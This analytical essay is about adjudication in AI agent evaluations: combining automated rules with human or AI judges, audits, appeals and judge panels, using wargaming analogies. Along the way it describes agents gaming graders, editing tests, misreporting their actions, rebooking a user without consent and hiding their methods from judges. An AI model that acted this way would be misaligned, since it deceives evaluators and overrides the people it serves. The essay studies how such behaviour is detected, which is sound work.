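Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, so whether Claude's upgrade counts as cheating does too. This is reasonable, but it lets an evaluator who dislikes a result decide afterwards that the test was meant to measure something else.

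Two more specific questions make that harder: whether the agent broke a rule it had been given, and whether the result would be worth anything if it were not being scored.

| Case | Broke a stated rule? | Useful without the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's crews of 101 | No | No |
| Vaid's code that passed a faulty test | Yes | No |
| Claude's upgrade and flight change | No | Yes, to the passenger |
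| Fischer flies to Gothenburg and takes a train | No | Yes |
| Fischer's agent rebooks her without asking | Yes | Possibly |

The second question is usually more informative. The crews of 101 were legal but pointless outside the game, because real crews do not shrink to the next power of ten. Eurisko's strategy of building many cheap ships, however, might work in a real battle, because Lanchester's equations also give a large advantage to greater numbers. Lenat's fleet combined this possibly sound strategy with several pure exploits, so organisers who banned the whole fleet would have lost the good idea too.

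Usefulness is not enough, as Fischer's unwanted rebooking shows. The flight may suit her perfectly, but the agent had no right to choose it for her. Usefulness also doesn't settle Claude's case, because the passenger and the airline want different things.

An evaluator also needs the agent to describe an unusual method honestly in order to consider it fairly. Lenat, for example, told his last opponent exactly how the unhittable ship worked. An agent that hides its method may be exploiting the grader even if its result looks useful, and its other reports become harder to trust.

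A fixed rule is poor at separating exploits from good solutions, because it fails good solutions nobody foresaw and, by definition, passes exploits. Somebody has to look at the result and recognise the problem, as the Traveller organisers did in 1981. They could then close the loophole, but Lenat's second win shows the limits of closing loopholes one at a time. Anthropic had more success when it stated the policy's purpose instead of banning the two methods individually. That worked because the model was trying to follow the policy, so it would not have worked on Eurisko, which was only trying to win.

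Judges can do better than rules because they can compare what an agent did with what the task was for. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats that an automated check would have passed. This doesn't prove good judgement, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have caught them too, but a judge that reads the code at least has a chance of seeing the trick. It loses that advantage if it relies on the agent's own account, as many of the judges in *Gaming the Judge* did. A judge also needs to know the purpose of the task. If it has only the airline's written policy, it has no better evidence than Claude did about whether the airline would mind the upgrade, and whoever wrote the policy is best placed to answer that.

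## Procedures that combine rules with judgement

If a program checks only the airline's database, an agent cannot pass by making a false report. A person who reads the conversation can accept Lena Fischer's flight to Gothenburg, even though nobody planned for it. Many wargamers and evaluators therefore want to use both rules and judgement. The strongest version of their position is that evaluators should use rules for whatever a program can reliably check, use judgement for the rest, and publish where the boundary lies.

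Once a program has settled a fact, the agent cannot persuade the judge otherwise, and the judge cannot change it on a second reading. The judge then has fewer questions to answer, and a reader who distrusts the judge knows which part of the result to distrust. In Fischer's case, a program can check what she was charged and whether she sent any message before her booking changed, but somebody still has to decide whether "that might work" counted as consent.

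Wargamers draw a similar boundary. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025), Tom Mouat, who runs the British armed forces' wargaming school, separates events with usable records, such as a marksman's hit rate or a missile's reliability in trials, from "unmeasurable" ones such as politics, morale and deeply held beliefs. The boundary can move if someone finds a reliable way to check something that used to need judgement.

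### Rulings that start from a rule

Semi-rigid adjudication needs a limit on how far the judge may depart from the rules, as Meckel's five-column casualty table limited his umpire. An article from CSIAC, a US defence information centre, suggests a computerised version in which a program calculates a range of likely combat results and the referees choose one. It also discusses letting referees ignore the program's results, which would remove the limit.

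A pass or fail has no middle value, so the procedure has to limit the grounds on which a judge can change it, like the two grounds the judge had in Fischer's case. The judge's reason should also point to evidence. "She accepted the Saturday flight in her fourth message" is easy to check, unlike "the service was good overall."

Suppose the program passes 120 of 200 runs. The judge changes 14 fails to passes and 6 passes to fails, which leaves 128 passes. The evaluator can publish both success rates, 60 and 64 per cent, with the 20 reversals and the judge's reasons for them, so that a reader who rejects those reasons can still use the program's result.

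The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) recommends a more open version for games about changing what people think and do. The rules produce a provisional result, which the players discuss before anyone settles the final one. In one such game, the provisional result came from a diagram that linked factors such as poverty, violent incidents and regional stability. Experts could trace how one change led to another and suggest corrections. The discussion also gave analysts a record of the players' reasoning.

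Having a judge start from a rule's result takes longer than applying the rule alone, and a bad result may influence the judge. Epstein's AI judges were much more consistent when they started from the rulebook's number, but they might have been just as consistent if that number had been wrong.

### Whether an override brings back the old problem

One objection to overrides is that they restore the discretion the rule was supposed to remove. Epstein's two judges had the same permission to adjust the rulebook's difficulty, but one used it far more often, so the wording of the permission evidently did not determine how much freedom each judge took. The clinicians who could overrule a formula also tended to make the results less accurate.

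Supporters can concede that an override brings back discretion and reply that people use it at a known point and leave a record. Removing the override would only prevent anyone from correcting the rule author's mistakes in a particular case. The scores would still depend on human judgement, because the author used plenty of it in writing the rule.

An evaluator can also test whether the overrides help. In the example above, experts could read the 20 reversed runs without seeing either verdict. If they agreed with the program on 12 of them and the judge on 8, the reversals would have made the results worse, and the evaluator could go back to the program's verdicts. The evaluator should count reversals separately for each agent. If a judge changed 12 runs from fail to pass for the developer's own agent and 2 for a competitor's, someone should investigate the difference.

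I think the reply succeeds only if somebody does this checking.

 If nobody reads the judge's reasons, the procedure is free adjudication with more paperwork.

### Splitting the score

Another way to limit a judge is to let it decide only part of the score. Epstein proposes that a program should score everything it can check mechanically, such as whether the agent kept its commitments, made the required tool calls and stayed within its constraints. The judge would score the rest, and the evaluator would state how much of the score depends on the judge.

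Suppose the program's score R and the judge's score J both run from 0 to 100, and the judge controls 15 per cent of the total:

total = 0.85 × R + 0.15 × J

Replacing the judge can move an agent's total by at most 15 points, and only if J goes from 0 to 100 or the reverse. But a much smaller change can reorder two agents with similar totals:

| | Program's score | First judge | Total | Second judge | Total |
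|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 60 | 77.0 | 40 | 74.0 |
| Agent B | 76 | 70 | 75.1 | 80 | 76.6 |

The winner changed even though neither total moved by more than three points. Agent A would be certain to win under any judge only if it led by more than 17.6 points on the program's score, because 0.85 × 17.6 is about 15, the most that the judge's scores can add to the gap. With a pass mark, a similarly small change can decide whether a run close to the mark passes or fails.

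The judge's stated share of the total score can also understate the judge's influence on the ranking. Suppose the program's part counts for 85% of the total and the judge's part for 15%. If ten agents all score between 95 and 97 on the program's part, it can separate their totals by at most 1.7 points. The judge's part can separate them by up to 15 points, so it may decide nearly the whole ranking. Evaluators should therefore report how much the judge's scores contribute to the differences between agents, as well as their weight in the formula.

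Adding points together also lets good work on one item make up for a serious failure on another. An agent that rebooked Fischer without asking might still earn enough points for speed, price and politeness to pass. If consent is essential, it should be a condition of passing rather than an item worth points.

### Reviewing failures and suspicious passes

Experts can also review runs after the automated grader has scored them, reading only those where it is most likely to be wrong. They read failures to find good work that the rule does not cover, and suspicious passes to find exploits. A pass might look suspicious because the agent edited the tests, finished unusually quickly or reported an action that does not appear in its tool calls.

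Suppose a program passes 700 of 1,000 runs and a search marks 40 of those passes as suspicious. Experts read all 40, plus random samples of the failures and the other passes:

| Group | Runs | Experts read | Wrong verdicts found | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 300 | 60 | 9 | 45 |
| Suspicious passes | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Other passes | 660 | 60 | 3 | 627 |

The estimated success rate is 68.2 per cent, and the experts have read 160 runs instead of 1,000. At half an hour per run, that saves 420 hours.

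The 60 ordinary passes are worth reviewing, even though 57 of them were fine. The three errors suggest about 33 bad runs among the 660, slightly more than the experts found among the suspicious passes. This estimate is rough, because three errors in 60 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1 to 14 per cent, or 7 to 92 bad runs. A search finds only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to look for, so a random sample is the main protection against other kinds.

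The reviewers should not know how the program scored a run or which agent produced it. They should also read the same share of every agent's runs, because checking only the leader's failures, as happened with CORE-Bench, can raise the leader's score but not lower it.

In log review, a reviewer reads the trajectory to see how the agent worked, as well as to correct verdicts. This includes looking for behaviour that no criterion mentions, such as inventing a phone number. Reading takes time, and two reviewers may notice different things.

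### Appeals

An appeal lets someone point out evidence the adjudicator missed. The Information Warfighter Exercise, a US Marine Corps wargame designed by the research organisation RAND, includes something like an appeal in each ruling. As the UK Ministry of Defence describes it, the judges first score how difficult an action is and how well the team has planned it. The team then gives three reasons the action should work, its opponents give three reasons it should not, and the team may answer. The judges revise their scores and combine them into a target number, and a dice roll decides the result.

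Both sides have a say before the ruling, while it is still easy to change. A verdict on a finished agent run is easier to reconsider later, because nothing has happened as a result of it. Fischer's agent or its developer could point to the message in which she chose a refund and ask another judge to review the verdict.

However, people rarely appeal against verdicts that favour them. If a developer challenges 20 false fails and none of its false passes, the final score will be too high even if every correction is right. Developers with more staff can also file more appeals. An evaluator can reduce this bias by asking a second reviewer to challenge passes, as the opposing team does in the Marine Corps game, and by applying every correction to all the agents.

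Appeals also reward persuasive writing, which already misleads some AI judges. It would be safer to accept only appeals that cite something in the record, such as a message or a database entry, and to ignore the agent's general defence of its work. Epstein's software lets a player answer the judge once before the dice roll, but he could not test this feature because his players followed a script.

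### Mouat's cards

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, describes a simple way to run one. Matrix games have few set rules. A player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should succeed, and the others give reasons why it might fail. For policy and analytical games, Mouat recommends settling the matter by estimative probability:

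1. After the arguments, everyone present privately chooses a card showing a chance of success. They do not discuss it.
2. They all reveal their cards at once.
3. The facilitator takes the most common estimate or the median, which is the middle one, and the group briefly discusses any estimate far from the rest.
4. Percentage dice decide whether the action succeeds.

Choosing privately stops people from copying a senior officer or whoever speaks first. Mouat bases the method on research into crowds, which suggests that groups estimate well when their members know different things and judge independently. According to Epstein, a later edition recommends the median for groups smaller than about twenty, because extreme estimates affect it less. It also tells organisers to record the spread.

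Suppose Fischer's agent asks the airline to hold the last Friday seat for twenty minutes while she decides, and the scenario doesn't specify whether the airline will agree. Four judges put the chance at 10, 70, 70 and 90 per cent. The median is 70, the mean is 60 and the spread is 80 points. If the dice show 64, the airline holds the seat if the median is used but not if the mean is.

The judge who chose 10 then explains that the airline's system releases unpaid seats immediately. If so, the other three have missed a fact, and their votes should not override it. The evaluator should look up how the system works and make the answer a rule. Taking the median gives the game a result quickly, but the spread in the judges' answers may mean they were answering a question they could have checked.

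Each ruling takes several people's time, and competitive players may choose the card that helps their own side. Mouat suggests that organisers may have to stop players from voting on their own arguments. In a panel scoring a finished run, each judge could estimate the chance that the run meets the standard. The run could then pass if the median estimate was above 50 per cent, with no need for dice.

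In a separate voting method, Mouat lets players answer "not sure". When a vote is close, many such answers suggest that people do not care much about the result, while few suggest that it divides them. In an evaluation, many unsure judges might mean that the rubric is unclear.

### Panels of AI judges

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large AI judge with several smaller ones from different developers and averaging their scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) report in *RoPoLL* that the panel did as well as a single large judge or better, but they think averaging is risky because a judge may fail completely. It might give everything a high score, refuse to answer, or send a reply that the evaluator's software cannot read and records as zero.

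If two of three judges correctly give an answer 4 out of 4 and the third's unreadable reply counts as zero, the mean is 2.7 and the median is 4. Such failures are common enough to matter. On one set of tasks, an average of 3.4 per cent of replies across 13 judges were unreadable, and the smallest judge gave unreadable replies to 33 per cent of the multilingual prompts. These replies are easier to detect than a judge that praises everything. An evaluator should first try to detect them and ask the judge again, which is simpler than using a new statistical method.

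Judges often give several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity. Taking the median of each separately can produce a combination that no judge chose. Epstein made this mistake in an early version of his panel, which combined the judges' difficulties and bonuses separately. That version gave a different difficulty from the corrected method on 307 of 378 rulings.

Acharya and colleagues combine judges' scores using the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from all the judges' sets. It resists extreme errors as long as fewer than half of the judges fail. When the researchers corrupted 30 per cent of cases in one way, three small judges combined like this were more accurate than a single model about 18 times their total size. Because the corruption was artificial, these tests show that the method can withstand such failures but give little evidence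 of how often they happen. When the judges' errors were only random noise, the ordinary average worked better.

No way of combining scores helps much when most judges make the same mistake. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10 per cent of runs. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent. Now suppose that on half of the runs the judges always give the same verdict, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent on the other half. The majority is then wrong on 6.4 per cent of runs (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2.8), and adding more judges of the same kind cannot reduce this below 5 per cent.

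In that example, the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5. This is realistic, since Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between failures in their panels. Using models from different developers may help, but they can still learn the same mistakes from similar training data.

In Epstein's benchmark on Australian clinical policy, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI checking the answer key agreed with them over the official source. Someone had to read the policy to catch the mistake, because a larger panel of similar models would probably have made everyone more confident in it.

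### Rotation, confidence and comparison

The UK handbook also suggests rotating players and adjudicators between games when umpires have little data, so that one person's view does not shape every result. Agent evaluators can rotate judges too, but each judge should score a similar mix of the agents' runs. If one judge scores all of Agent A's runs and another scores all of Agent B's, nobody can tell whether the agents or the judges caused a difference in scores.

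According to the handbook, adjudicators should also record their reasons and how confident they are in each outcome, and spend more effort on the outcomes that matter most. A sponsor who reads "low confidence, because we have no data on how this audience reacts" can see which result needs further study. AI judges can write similar statements, but the judges in Epstein's panel always reported fairly high confidence. An evaluator would learn more by asking what evidence was missing, or by running the judge again to see whether the verdict changes.

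Finally, the handbook recommends using several adjudication methods and comparing the results. If a rule, an expert and a panel all reach the same outcome, the organisers can be more confident in it. If they disagree, the organisers learn the range of plausible outcomes. Using several methods takes more time, and agreement is reassuring only if the methods use different information. For example, an automated grader and a judge that read only the final database will both miss Fischer's lack of consent.

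These recommendations come from practitioners' experience, not from experiments comparing games with and without them. According to the handbook, nobody has a definitively proven way to run influence wargames.

### What an evaluator should publish

Readers of an evaluation need to know how the judging worked. Epstein proposes that evaluators publish an adjudication statement with eight items. Here is an example statement for an invented comparison of two airline agents, A and B, on 200 tasks each. A program awards up to 85 points and an AI judge up to 15, and a run needs 80 points to pass.

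| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Method | The judge answers three yes-or-no questions worth 5 points each. It may not depart from the rubric. If it answers "not sure", an expert decides. |
| 2. Judge | The model's exact version, provider, temperature, length limit and reasoning setting. It receives one direct request and has no tools. Unreadable replies get two retries, then go to an expert. |
| 3. Rubric | Published in full. The judge sees the airline's policy first, then the questions, then the trajectory. |
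| 4. Agreement between judges | A model from another developer changed 20 of 400 verdicts (5%). |
| 5. Judge's share | 15 of 100 points. These points could decide the verdict in 52 runs. |
| 6. Human audit | Two airline employees read 60 random runs without seeing the verdicts. They found 4 false fails and 2 false passes. |
| 7. Rulings behind each conclusion | "A passes more often than B" rests on 400 runs. "A always asks before changing a booking" rests on 22. |
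| 8. Noise floor | The same judge changed 12 of 400 verdicts on a second reading (3%). |

Suppose A passed 142 runs and B passed 132. The statement shows that a different judge changed 20 verdicts, twice A's lead, so the order could depend on the judge. A developer who saw only the totals might choose A without knowing this. The statement also shows that the noise floor of 3 per cent understates how often the judge changed the verdicts it could affect. There were only 52 of those, and it changed 12, or 23 per cent.

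The claim that A always asks for consent is even weaker, because an agent that forgets to ask one time in eight has about a 5 per cent chance of asking in all 22 runs.

Epstein says evaluators can fill in everything except the noise floor from records they already keep. That is optimistic, since many have never run a second judge or a human audit. In his own statement, he admits that he did not record the judges' exact versions or temperatures and had no human audit. Such admissions help readers see what they cannot conclude.

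The eight items also focus on the judge and omit how often the fixed checks are wrong. In a mixed procedure, a faulty program can distort the score more than an inconsistent judge, especially if the program determines 85 per cent of it. Evaluators should therefore report false passes and false fails separately for the program's part as well.

### Choosing a procedure for the purpose

An evaluator who wants to rank agents should put consistency first. Fixed checks should score everything they can score accurately, and the same judges should answer narrow questions about every agent. The grounds for an override should be the same for every agent, and experts should review equal samples of each agent's passes and failures. If the remaining errors are larger than the gap between two agents, the evaluator should report a tie.

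Looking for unforeseen behaviour requires much more freedom. Several people with different expertise should read the logs before they see a rubric. They do not need to agree, because an invented phone number is still in the log even if only one of four readers notices it. Epstein expects more specific rubrics to make judges agree more but notice fewer unlisted behaviours, such as an honest refusal or a sensible warning. He plans to test this by planting such behaviours in agents' work and varying the rubric's level of detail.

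The two approaches can be used in sequence. The handbook describes a series of events planned for a NATO headquarters, in which an open-ended matrix game was to identify ideas for the later games and a training exercise near the end was to use semi-rigid adjudication. The series did not take place because of operational commitments caused by the war in Ukraine. Evaluators could similarly read logs to find problems, write checks for them, and keep reading a sample of logs for new problems.

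When a test checks whether a system has crossed a safety threshold, missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm, so experts should first review the results that suggest the system is safe. Suppose a developer tests whether an agent can break into a protected network, using a program that looks for a copied file with a particular name. An agent that breaks in but saves the file under another name will fail, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the agent is harmless. Experts should therefore read the failures first. If the program looks for forbidden behaviour instead, a pass means only that it found none, so experts should start with the passes.

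Either the program or the judge should be able to trigger a fuller investigation, and neither should be able to cancel the other's warning. If their errors are independent and each misses 20 per cent of dangerous cases, only 4 per cent will get past both. But there will be more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless cases, again independently, together they will flag 19 per cent. The procedure would be less protective than this calculation suggests if the program and the judge tend to miss the same dangerous cases.

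A panel's median is also a poor guide to danger. If four experts put the chance that an agent crossed the threshold at 10, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the median is 15 per cent. The median limits the fourth expert's influence, which may be reasonable in a ranking, but in a safety decision somebody should find out what that expert saw before the developer releases the system.
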